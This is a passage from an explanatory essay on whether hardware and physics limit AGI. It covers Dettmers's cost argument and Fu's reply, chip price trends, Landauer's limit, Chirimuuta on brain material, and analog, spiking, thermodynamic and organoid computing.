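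To find a real candidate, psychologists could look for a task where the time people need grows slowly as the problem gets larger, while the time every known classical program needs grows exponentially. They would have to rule out that people are using a shortcut that gives good answers only in familiar cases, since a programmer could copy it.

If people could do a task that is exponentially harder for a digital computer, that would be strong evidence that the brain is a quantum computer. If neurons work classically, the time needed to simulate them digitally grows in proportion to the amount of brain activity and the detail of the model. The simulation may be enormously slower than the brain, but the slowdown does not grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task, so nothing people do could be exponentially harder for a digital machine. The case for quantum AGI therefore depends on the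 same evidence as the case for quantum effects in thought, and that evidence is missing.

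## Dettmers's argument from the cost of digital chips

A digital computer might be able to do everything people do and still cost too much to build or run. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that AI will reach such a limit within a few years. He is best known for methods that run large AI models on modest hardware by storing their weights in fewer bits. He thinks that people who forecast AGI treat computation as abstract and forget that it takes chips, energy and money.

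### Why Dettmers expects progress to stall

Dettmers starts with the cost of moving numbers from a chip's memory to the circuits that calculate with them. Smaller transistors make calculation much more efficient but help less with moving data, and he says that the cost of movement grows with the square of the distance. For example, a processor's small and large caches use the same memory technology, but the large ones are slower because their data are farther away.

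Suppose an AI model has 100 billion weights of 8 bits each. To produce one word for one user, a chip has to fetch all 100 billion bytes and do about 200 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Nvidia's B300, a leading chip of 2025, can do 4,500 trillion such operations a second but can fetch only about 8 trillion bytes. Fetching the weights takes about 12.5 milliseconds and the calculations take about 0.04 milliseconds, so the calculating circuits are idle more than 99 percent of the time. Companies reduce this waste by serving many users at once, which lets the chip use each weight many times before fetching the next.

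Dettmers then argues that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. Suppose each equal step in an AI model's ability takes ten times as much computing as the last. If a dollar also buys ten times as much computing by the time of the next step, that step costs no more than the previous one. If chips have stopped improving, the cost of a training run rises from a billion dollars to ten billion, and then to a hundred billion.

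Dettmers thinks chips have stopped improving. AI developers mostly use graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for video games. He says GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018, and later gains came from features that manufacturers can add only once, such as arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He expects improvements in how engineers connect chips to run out in 2026 or 2027, and he predicted that scaling would become physically infeasible after one or perhaps two more years.

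His last reason is that AGI, as he defines it, must be able to do everything people can do, including physical work. He thinks robots will have little impact because training data from the physical world are too expensive, factories already have specialized machines, and many remaining tasks are not worth automating, such as unloading his dishwasher, which takes him two minutes.

This last reason is weak. Plumbing and caring for the elderly take place in messy surroundings and are worth a lot of money. Even if nobody would pay for a household robot, engineers might still be able to build one. The reason is also irrelevant if AGI means the ability to do people's intellectual tasks.

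Expensive progress can still be valuable. An AI model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task without a mistake about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it does so about 90 percent of the time. A gain of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps can therefore make an unreliable assistant useful.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego and a vice president at Together AI, answered a week later in an essay called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his case. He says leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' theoretical computing power, and running the finished model often uses less than 10 percent. Fu also argues that current models reflect older hardware, because developers trained them before the newest chips were available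 in large numbers.

There is other evidence of waste. The Information reports that xAI was getting about 11 percent of the theoretical computing power of its around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to a person who had seen an internal memo.

Fu sees the idle circuits as room for improvement, while Dettmers thinks much of a chip's advertised speed is useless because memory cannot keep up. Both can be partly right, since better software can reuse data more often but can't eliminate the need to move it. Even raising utilization from 20 to 100 percent would give only a one-time fivefold increase in useful computing, and no real training run gets close to 100.

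Dettmers's own work supports Fu's point about software. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he describes improving a small AI model's results on a standard programming test without a better chip. At first the model solved almost none of the problems, and it often misspelled the names of functions it was trying to look up. When he added a program that matched these names to the nearest real ones, the model solved 7 percent. Making sure that its commands ended with the required closing tag raised this to 14 percent, and further changes raised it to 24 percent.

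Dettmers also praises small companies whose models nearly match the leading ones with far fewer resources. He presents this as a danger to firms that have spent heavily on data centres, but it also weakens his case against AGI. If better methods can replace so much hardware, AI could keep progressing after hardware stops improving.

### Chip prices since 2018

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected data on 102 chips released from 2007 to 2025. The 16-bit speed per dollar rose by 40.8 percent a year, doubling about every two years. Memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can fetch data) per dollar rose by only 7.8 percent a year, doubling about every nine years. These are averages over the whole period, so they could hide a slowdown after 2018.

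Figures from Epoch AI provide a more direct test. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so halving the bits and doubling the speed leaves the result unchanged. On this measure, Nvidia's GB300 gave about 3.7 times as much performance per dollar in late 2025 as the A100 did in early 2023, and both chips came out after 2018. Across all the AI chips in Epoch AI's data, performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. It was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so a short pause is poor evidence that progress has ended.

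Dettmers was therefore wrong that performance per cost stopped improving, if performance means calculating speed. He could reply that both datasets use the manufacturers' theoretical speeds, which real programs seldom reach. Memory bandwidth per dollar has grown slowly, which supports this reply. But the dates are also a problem for his account of one-off features, because three of the six he lists (16-bit arithmetic, special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, and high-bandwidth memory) arrived in Nvidia's data-centre chips in 2016 and 2017.

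Dettmers's argument about precision is stronger. Manufacturers have cut precision from 16 bits to 4, and they can halve it only twice more before reaching a single bit.

Part of the cost of computing comes from chip sellers' profit margins rather than from physics. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. The estimate uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Competition could therefore make computing cheaper even if chips stopped improving.

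### AI progress in 2026

Dettmers's forecast runs to the end of 2027, but the results from its first year counted against it. He had suggested that Google's Gemini model might mark a plateau. In 2026 Claude did much of the work on a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, GPT-6 Astra nearly solved a test of unfamiliar game-like environments, and the best score on a research group's real office tasks rose sharply within three weeks.

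This is what Fu would expect if newer chips were starting to improve results, since Blackwell chips made up most of the spending on AI chips from mid-2025. The scores don't show how much of the improvement came from new chips and how much from larger budgets or better training methods. If most of it came from better methods, Dettmers could still be right that further scaling will bring little improvement. He would still be wrong to infer that AGI will not happen, because that doesn't depend on where the improvement comes from.

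Dettmers still considers AI useful. In January 2026 he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90 percent of code and text, and that an AI model had written more than 95 percent of his essay against AGI, mostly from his dictation. According to *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), a MAD Podcast episode with both men, Fu thinks agents are now good enough to help write the low-level programs that control GPUs. If so, AI can help recover some of the computing power that developers now waste.

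### Landauer's limit

Physics does set a minimum energy cost for some computing, but today's chips are nowhere near it. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and a machine resets it to 0. The cell had two possible states before the reset and has one afterwards, so its entropy falls by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much. At temperature *T*, this requires heat of at least

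*E* = *kT* ln 2

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to

(1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin) × (310 kelvin) × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules.

A brain running on 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second.

The limit applies to silicon, living tissue and any other material. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, treats it as a case of a more general minimum on the energy that irreversible computation must dissipate. A computation that never erases anything can in principle avoid this loss, because each of its steps can be undone.

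According to Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures, the B300 uses 1,100 watts. At its top speed of 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, each operation takes about 2.4 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules, roughly 80 million times Landauer's limit, the minimum for erasing one bit. This comparison overstates the gap because a multiplication erases many bits, perhaps hundreds, but the chip still uses several hundred thousand times the minimum. Engineers will run into other obstacles long before Landauer's limit, such as the energy needed to send signals along wires and to keep heat from flipping bits at random.

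These figures do not show how many operations a brain performs. At the B300's efficiency, 20 watts would power about 80 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but this figure applies only to the chip. Landauer's limit gives only an upper limit on how many bits the brain could erase, and the brain may erase far fewer. Scientists also do not agree on what would count as one operation in a brain. It could be a neuron firing, a synapse releasing its transmitter or a protein changing shape, and each choice gives a very different total.

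The limit still gives reason to doubt some estimates. Philip Kurian's figures for protein fibres imply that the whole brain performs up to 10<sup>24</sup> operations a second. If each operation erased a bit, the brain would give off at least 3,000 watts of heat. So either nearly all of these operations erase nothing, or the brain performs far fewer of them.

The brain is still remarkably efficient. In a forum comment, tim_dettmers wrote that it packs in far more computing than any classical computer people will ever be able to design, and that silicon built as densely would overheat. This is a strong claim, since estimates of how many operations the brain performs are uncertain. Density also matters less for a machine that can spread its chips across a building.

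### Chirimuuta's argument from the brain's material

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta gives a reason to expect that a digital copy of a brain would be very expensive. *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), her article in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, sets aside whether such a copy is possible in principle and asks whether anyone could feasibly make one. She calls a system practically medium independent if a formal description of it accounts for all its known abilities and people could feasibly implement that description in a fundamentally different material. She argues that brains fail this test:

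1. Brains evolved under severe limits on energy.
2. The cheapest way to process information is to exploit as many properties of the available material as possible.
3. The more a system does this, the harder it is to reproduce in another material.
4. So brains probably depend heavily on the properties of living cells, and a digital machine could reproduce everything they do only at an enormous cost.

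She illustrates the second step with a person signalling with one arm. If the arm can only be up or down, it conveys one bit. If an observer can tell 16 angles apart, it conveys four bits, but a lamp that is either on or off can't use the same code. Digital computers resemble the lamp because their designers deliberately ignore most of what the material can do. This makes the machines reliable and easy to reprogram but wastes energy.

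She points to chemical signals in the brain. Much of the brain's signalling consists of local reactions between molecules that use little energy, and neurons have many kinds of chemical sensors. Artificial neural networks leave out nearly all of this. Researchers can simulate the chemistry on computers, but simulating even one circuit involved in a mental task would take an infeasible amount of computing.

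The argument makes it plausible that an exact copy would need a lot of computing, but it does not show how much. Chirimuuta acknowledges that nobody has yet estimated how much computing a model of both the electrical and the chemical signals would need. It is also unclear how much of the chemistry matters for thinking. She cites a 2018 study in which an extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a detailed one.

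Copying a brain is different from matching its abilities. Computer chips also have physical advantages of their own, since transistors switch about a million times faster than neurons fire. A person with pencil and paper would take absurdly long to imitate a laptop, yet people can do many things that laptops can't. The difficulty of imitating one machine with another is therefore weak evidence of which tasks each can do.

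Chirimuuta accepts much of this. She considers "human-like AGI" infeasible on digital hardware, and by that term she means a system that would gain consciousness and understanding by approximating the brain's algorithms. She allows that digital networks may have an "alien" kind of intelligence. If such an intelligence could do the full range of people's intellectual tasks, it would still be AGI as most researchers use the term.

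### Ten chips or ten thousand

Chirimuuta cites a comparison between the brain, which uses 17 watts, and a large computing cluster, which uses 2 million. The cluster uses about 120,000 times as much power, but if it did the work of 120,000 people, it would use no more than their brains do. Buyers will also compare the cost of a machine with a worker's wages, which are much higher than the cost of feeding a brain.

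Suppose a digital worker needed ten B300 chips running all day. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, their electricity would cost about $26 a day. Even at about $26,000 each, the 2025 price of Nvidia's older H100, the chips would cost $260,000, or roughly $140 a day over five years. A company might pay that for a machine that could do a skilled job day and night.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers a much worse case, in which a data centre needs 10,000 high-end GPUs for every robot it controls. For each robot, electricity would cost about $26,000 a day and the chips at least $260 million, so almost nobody would replace a person with a robot.

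Cost arguments can establish a price of this kind, and perhaps the earliest date at which digital AGI would be affordable, but they cannot show that digital AGI is impossible. A better algorithm that cut the number of chips from 10,000 to ten would change the conclusion without any new physics, and cheaper chips could too.

The same uncertainty affects how much any rival substrate would matter. If digital AGI needs 10,000 chips per worker, a device that did the same work for a thousandth of the cost could determine whether AGI is practical. If digital AGI needs ten, the device would only make an affordable machine cheaper. The device would also have to compete with future digital chips. If performance per dollar kept growing by 49 percent a year, and the device took ten years to develop, those chips would be about 54 times as cost-effective as today's.

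## Analog chips, brain-like chips and living neurons

Engineers and biologists are working on several kinds of hardware that might do the work of digital chips with less energy. Analog in-memory chips do arithmetic inside the memory that holds an AI model's weights. Spiking chips imitate the pulses that neurons send each other. Thermodynamic chips use electrical noise to draw random samples, and some laboratories compute with living neurons.

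Nobody has shown that any of these exceeds Turing's limit, and analog machines that can tolerate small errors compute exactly what a Turing machine can. The usual aim is to make computing more efficient, which is how *The physics of novel computation* (Perkowitz, 2026) presents alternatives of this sort.

### Multiplying with resistors

Running an AI model consists largely of multiplying matrices of weights by lists of inputs. A digital chip must first fetch the weights from memory, and Dettmers's argument rests on the resources this takes. In an analog in-memory chip, the weights stay where they are. *ROMER* (2026) describes the usual design, a grid of wires with a memory device at each crossing. Each device's conductance, which is how easily it lets current through, represents one weight.

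A grid of four resistors shows how this works. Suppose the first output has weights 3 and 1, the second has weights 2 and 4, and the inputs are 2 and 1. The outputs should be 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 and 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 8.

1. Set the conductances in the first column to 30 and 10 microsiemens, and those in the second column to 20 and 40.
2. Apply 0.2 volts to the first row and 0.1 volts to the second.
3. By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor is its conductance times the voltage. The first column's resistors therefore pass 6 and 1 microamps, and the second column's pass 4 and 4.
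4. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into a wire add up. The columns deliver 7 and 8 microamps, which are the two answers.

A grid with a thousand rows and a thousand columns does a million multiplications at once in the same way. To represent negative weights, engineers use pairs of resistors and subtract one current from the other.

If the 30-microsiemens resistor's conductance is 10 percent too high, at 33 microsiemens, the first column delivers 7.6 microamps, an error of almost 9 percent, while the second column is still right. The same 10 percent error in the 10-microsiemens resistor would change the first answer by only 1.4 percent. The size of the error also depends on the inputs, so a single fixed correction to the output can't remove it.

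Random errors matter less in larger grids because they partly cancel. When 1,000 resistors contribute equally to a column and each is off by about 10 percent in a random direction, the total is off by only about 0.3 percent. But the errors do not cancel if all the resistors drift the same way. Errors also matter much more when large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, leaving a small total.

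### A neural network in flash memory

*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip from IBM and Micron that multiplies inside flash memory, the kind phones use for storage. The researchers set each device to one of 16 conductances and put all 11 million weights of an image-recognition network on the chip. The chip correctly classified 95.96 percent of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten categories, compared with 96.39 percent for the same network in software. The gap was larger on a harder test with 100 categories, where the chip got 76.57 percent and the software got 79.8 percent. An ordinary computer did the steps between the multiplications.

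The main advance is that more weights fit in a given area of chip. At 4.8 million per square millimetre, a model with 100 billion weights would need about 200 square centimetres, compared with about 15,000 at the density of the phase-change memory chip in the table.

| Chip in Narayanan and colleagues' comparison | Weights on the chip | Weights per mm² | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
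| Flash memory (IBM and Micron), analog | 24 million | 4.8 million | 4.2 |
| Older type of flash memory, 2022, analog | 76 million | 410,000 | 5.2 |
| Phase-change memory, 2023, analog | 8.5 million | 66,000 | 20 |
| Resistive memory, 2025, analog | 64,000 | 3,900 | 20.7 |
| Static memory, 2026, digital | 128,000 | 137,000 | 62.8 |

The analog chip's energy efficiency is less impressive. Nvidia's B300 does about 4.1 trillion operations per joule at its top speed, almost the same as the analog chip from IBM and Micron. The B300 uses 8-bit weights, while the analog chip's errors are about what 3-bit or 4-bit digital weights would give. In real use the B300 is often idle until data arrives, so the analog chip could still be more efficient, but Narayanan and colleagues measured the analog chip's power only while it repeated a handful of multiplications.

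The most efficient chip in the table is digital, and it also calculates inside its memory. This suggests that much of the energy saving comes from keeping weights and arithmetic together, and that analog currents are not essential. However, its efficiency figure leaves out the energy for reloading weights, and the chip holds so few that it would have to reload them constantly to run a large model.

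Analog chips can do much better on a task that suits them. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) reports that a chip from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences reconstructed the folded surface of a brain in under half a second. According to the team, this was 50 to 478 times faster than systems using Nvidia's A100. The A100 dates from 2020, and the team designed its chip for this kind of problem, so the result is weak evidence of how analog chips would do on general AI work. Each analog chip in the table holds less than a thousandth of the weights in a 100-billion-weight model.

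### What analog chips need from materials science

Phase-change and resistive memories store a weight in the physical state of a small piece of material, and that state is hard to control. According to Ulmann and colleagues, the main problems are that devices from the same production line differ, their conductance drifts over time, and they wear out after too much rewriting. Materials scientists would have to find a device that engineers can set accurately, that keeps its value for years, and that survives frequent updates. The Peking University team instead set out to use the drift of phase-change memory in the calculation, as Maier (2026) explains in *Turning a Flaw into Feature*.

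Every analog chip has its own defects, so a network trained once loses accuracy when its weights are copied to other chips. Developers have to adjust the network for each chip, and perhaps again later as the conductances drift. Researchers call this "mortal computation" because what a network has learned is tied to one piece of hardware and is lost with it. Digital chips don't need individual adjustment because they can all use exact copies of the same weights.

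Signal conversion is another drawback. Most analog chips convert their currents into digital numbers after each layer of a network, and the converters can use more energy and space than the analog arithmetic. A chip that stayed analog throughout would avoid this, but errors would build up from layer to layer. Ulmann and colleagues add that the energy and chip area needed for higher precision can grow exponentially with the number of bits. Analog hardware is therefore promising for AI models, which tolerate rough arithmetic, but a poor choice for calculations that need many exact digits.

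If engineers solved all these problems, analog chips would answer the objection that digital AGI costs too much. But faster multiplication would not help with uncomputable or intractable problems.

### Chips that send spikes

A neuron in the brain saves energy by staying silent most of the time, and spiking chips are designed to do the same. Each artificial neuron keeps a running total of its inputs, and this total slowly leaks away. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike to the neurons it connects to and starts again from zero.

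Suppose the threshold is 1, each incoming spike adds 0.4, and the neuron keeps 90 percent of its total from one time step to the next. Spikes at three consecutive steps bring the total to 0.4, then 0.76, then 1.08, so the neuron fires. If the same three spikes arrive ten steps apart, the total never gets above 0.59 and the neuron does not fire. The timing of spikes can therefore carry information.

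Intel's Loihi 2 is a research chip built on this principle. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) describes a language model with 370 million weights that ran on 24 of these chips, with one block per chip. The researchers chose a model that avoids the usual large matrix multiplications. In preliminary results, they report up to three times the speed and half the energy of similar-sized standard models on a small GPU for portable devices. A model with 100 billion weights would be about 270 times larger.

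Having fewer active neurons would save more energy. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) presents a sparser model of the same size. It should use about 3.5 times less energy than the original to read a prompt and 5.4 times less to write an answer. These estimates are based on the earlier measurements. Nobody has yet measured the savings on the chips.

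Spiking chips need very sparse activity to save energy, because each spike uses so much of it. *SpikeBill* (2026), a tool for estimating the energy use of spiking hardware, puts the energy for one spike arriving at one connection of the original Loihi at about 24 trillionths of a joule. The B300 at top speed needs only about half a trillionth of a joule to multiply one input by one weight and add the result. By these figures, Loihi would use less energy only if fewer than about one connection in fifty received a spike at each step. Loihi also uses about 51 trillionths of a joule per step to update each silent neuron. The comparison is unfair to Loihi in some ways, because it came out years before the B300 and a GPU rarely reaches its top speed.

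The main scientific problem is training. Developers train ordinary networks by calculating how a slight change in each weight would affect the error. In the example above, raising the weight from 0.40 to 0.41 changes nothing, because the neuron still fires at the third spike, so developers can't tell from the calculation whether to raise or lower the weight. Researchers usually get around this by training on GPUs and treating the neuron as if it responded smoothly. This works for many small tasks, but nobody has used it to produce a spiking model as capable as the leading AI models. Even a spiking model that capable would again offer a gain only in energy or speed, because a digital computer can add up leaky totals too.

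### Chips that compute with noise

Many AI methods need random samples. An image generator, for example, can start with random dots and turn them into a picture through many small, partly random changes. Digital chips produce random numbers with circuits of thousands of transistors, although transistors are naturally noisy. A thermodynamic chip uses that noise.

The designers give every possible state *x* of the circuit an energy *E*(*x*). If heat jostles the circuit and it has time to settle, it visits each state with a probability proportional to

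*e*<sup>−*E*(*x*)/*kT*</sup>

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. Low-energy states are the most common, so designers try to give good answers low energies.

Such a circuit can also do linear algebra, such as inverting a matrix. Suppose two voltages *x* and *y* have the energy *x*² + *xy* + *y*², in units of *kT*. This energy corresponds to a matrix with the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The voltages fluctuate around zero, and in the long run *x*² and *y*² each average 2/3, while *xy* averages −1/3. These averages are the entries of the inverse matrix, so it can be found by recording the noise. The weakness is precision, because each further decimal digit takes about 100 times as many samples.

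*Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) presents the first thermodynamic computer with continuously varying voltages, a circuit board of eight connected cells that inverted small matrices in this way. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on how fast, accurate and energy-efficient such a machine can be. Reaching these limits requires changing the circuit's settings along an ideal path, which nobody can calculate without already knowing the answer to the problem being solved. The paper therefore develops methods that come close to the limits without that knowledge.

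Researchers at the company Extropic have built noise circuits on an ordinary silicon chip. In *Taming non-equilibrium thermal fluctuations in subthreshold CMOS circuits*, Freitas, Massarelli and colleagues (2026) show that they can adjust how strongly two voltages fluctuate and how closely the voltages move together, and that a theory of transistor noise predicts the results well. They calculate that one random sample could take about a nanosecond and 15 billionths of a billionth of a joule. A single operation on the B300 takes about 16,000 times as much energy. They did not measure the energy per sample directly, and their figure leaves out the amplifiers that read the voltages. Their circuits have only two or three variables, while an image has thousands of pixels.

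Reported speed-ups need the same care. *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling* (Chao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that finds the factors of 4,891 by random sampling, in about 96 microseconds on average. The problem is small enough to solve with a pocket calculator, since trying the first nineteen prime numbers is enough to find the factors, 67 and 73. The machine was about 33,000 times faster than software that posed the problem in a standard way. Most of that gain came from posing the problem differently, which made an ordinary processor about 3,000 times faster. The special hardware made it another 11 times faster, and it used digital random numbers, not physical noise.

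The largest energy savings have only been estimated. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) describes a language model designed for the company's Z1 chip and estimates that it would be over 100 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100. Because the chip has few connections, each output in the model's sparse layers takes only four inputs. A second, digital chip does the steps that Z1 cannot. A more informative test would measure the whole system and compare it with a GPU running the best model of equal quality.

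Thermodynamic chips also need a training method that works for large networks. One candidate, which Ulmann and colleagues describe, is equilibrium propagation:

1. Give the circuit an input and let it settle.
2. Nudge its outputs slightly towards the right answer and let it settle again.
3. Adjust each weight according to how the squared voltage across its device changed between the two runs.

Training each device requires only that device's own voltages, so the circuit doesn't have to send error signals back through the network. The training also accounts for the particular chip's defects because it uses the chip's real behaviour. Nobody has yet trained a network as large as today's leading models this way. If the method works, it will reduce the energy needed for sampling. A digital computer can draw the same samples but uses more energy.

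### Neurons in a dish

Living neurons already produce general intelligence in people, so they are the only substrate on this list that is known to be good enough. Laboratory cultures are a long way from that. The best-known experiment is by Brett Kagan and colleagues, who in 2022 connected about 800,000 human or mouse neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) explains the set-up with human cells, which worked roughly like this:

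1. The neurons grew on a dense grid of electrodes, and pulses at some of the electrodes signalled where the ball was.
2. A computer recorded the activity at other electrodes and moved the paddle up or down accordingly.
3. After a hit, the neurons received a brief, regular stimulus. After a miss, they received several seconds of unpredictable stimulation.

The cultures got better at the game within minutes, though they still missed often. Kagan and colleagues attribute the improvement to neurons changing their activity in ways that make their input more predictable.

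In 2025 Moein Khajehnejad, Kagan and colleagues compared the cultures with three standard learning algorithms. The neurons did better when the algorithms were limited to about the same number of rounds. This is the most interesting result for living hardware, because people learn well from little experience and AI models often don't. But the algorithms started with no knowledge and are known to need a lot of practice, while a one-line program that moves the paddle towards the ball can play without any practice.

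Other groups use brain organoids grown from stem cells. *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids* (2025) reports an experiment in which a touch sensor read Braille letters and a computer turned its signals into pulses sent to the organoids. A program identified 61 percent of the letters correctly from one organoid's responses, and 83 percent from the responses of three. The organoids received no feedback, so they did not learn to read Braille. To show that the organoids helped identify the letters, researchers would have to give the same program the original pulses and see whether it did worse.

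Ash Robbins and colleagues used feedback to train mouse organoids that controlled a simulated cart with a pole balanced on it. Most organoids did better when a learning algorithm running on a digital computer chose the training pulses than when the pulses were random.

These results do not yet amount to a new kind of computer. *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids* (2026) states that it is unclear whether organoids do any organized computing beyond firing in unison. It also reports that their responses weaken with repeated stimulation, which is a problem for teaching them by repetition.

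### What living hardware would need

Organoids have no working blood supply. Oxygen seeps only a few tenths of a millimetre into living tissue, so the cells in the middle of a larger organoid die. Matching the volume of a human brain would take about 20 million organoids half a millimetre wide, and they would still lack the brain's long-range connections. Tissue engineers would need to grow blood vessels throughout the tissue and pump nutrients through them.

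The tissue must also live long enough to learn. In 2024 the Swiss company FinalSpark reported organoids that lived for more than 100 days, but a person's education takes many years. A culture performs mortal computation in a literal sense. When it dies, what it has learned is lost, because nobody can copy the strengths of its connections into another culture.

Reading and writing signals is also difficult. An electrode stimulates many neurons at once and records only those close to it, and most electrodes sit on the surface of an organoid. The researchers in the Braille experiment used a grid with few electrodes, and they note that denser grids are expensive and hard to get. Finally, biologists have no general theory of how to teach a piece of tissue. In an animal, hunger, pleasure and pain help determine which connections change, but experimenters have to devise pulses to train a culture.

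If biologists solved these problems, living hardware could address several of the objections to digital machines. It could use less power, although the pumps, incubators and computers around a culture now use far more than its cells do. It would also avoid Landgrebe and Smith's objection, because tissue grows without anyone having to model it. And if Seth is right that consciousness depends on life, living hardware could be conscious, while a digital chip could not.

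Kagan and colleagues used the word "sentience" in the title of their Pong paper, meaning the ability to respond to sensory input through adaptive internal processes. Other neuroscientists objected that readers would take it to mean the ability to feel. Lena Smirnova and colleagues, who proposed "organoid intelligence" as a research field in 2023, want ethicists to work alongside the laboratories from the start. They ask whether organoids could come to feel pain, and what researchers owe to the people whose cells they use.

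An organoid with a blood supply, a long life and rich sensory input would be more useful than today's organoids and also more likely to have experiences. Training it might involve giving it signals it tries to avoid, and ending the experiment would mean killing it. People who prefer living tissue because they think digital machines cannot be conscious have a particular reason to worry about harming it.

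### Evidence of a new ability

Much of the research on new hardware indirectly shows that digital computers can do what the hardware does. Whitelam (2025), in *Generative thermodynamic computing*, used digital simulations to show that a noisy circuit could turn random fluctuations into structured data. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) cites simulations in which thermodynamic chips use between a ten-thousandth and a millionth of a GPU's energy, and all its own demonstrations run in software. If a method works in a digital simulation, a digital computer can carry it out, so the physical device can only save time or energy.

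There is also no sign so far that a circuit with continuous voltages can do anything a digital computer can't imitate. Ulmann and colleagues report that an analog computer running Lorenz's chaotic equations diverged from a digital solution after about 0.29 seconds. But small differences grew at a rate of 0.909 on the analog machine, close to the accepted digital result of 0.906.

A device could still have an important advantage if it made an intractable problem tractable. A chip from the University of Hong Kong and Zhejiang University shows what it would take to establish this. According to GeekRadar's *A 96-variable chip tackles a network puzzle by letting its voltages settle* (2026), the chip works on Max-Cut, which means dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Max-Cut is NP-hard, and a network of 96 points has about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> possible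 divisions. The chip stores the links as conductances, and its voltages settle together into a state that represents a good division. During each run, the researchers gradually change the circuit's behaviour to help it escape from solutions that are better than similar ones but not the best overall.

The chip itself solved problems with 96 points, but the most striking figure, a time of at most one microsecond, comes from a simulation of a larger circuit for 800 points. That time leaves out loading the problem and reading the answer. A problem with 800 points has 319,600 possible links, and loading them at a billion a second would take about 320 microseconds, far longer than the calculation. Ordinary programs also find very good divisions of networks with thousands of points.

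To show more than greater efficiency, the researchers would have to test larger and larger networks and record the total time from loading the problem to checking the answer. They would also need to measure the energy, the number of components and the precision those components require, since any of these could grow exponentially while the time stays short. If all these measures grew slowly, while every known digital method took exponentially growing time to reach equally good answers, that would be serious evidence against the extended Church-Turing thesis.

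Living neurons need a different test, because nobody can yet simulate a culture in full detail. Researchers could choose a wide range of new tasks and give a culture and a digital system the same inputs, feedback and number of attempts. They should allow the digital system some training beforehand, since evolution gave the neurons a head start. They would also need to give other cultures random feedback, to check that the cultures getting real feedback improve by learning.

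Even if the tissue learned tasks that no digital system could learn from the same experience with any amount of computing, the cause might be a learning rule that programmers had not discovered. To show that the living material itself matters, biologists would have to find the process responsible, and simulations that included that process would have to keep failing even as they became more accurate.
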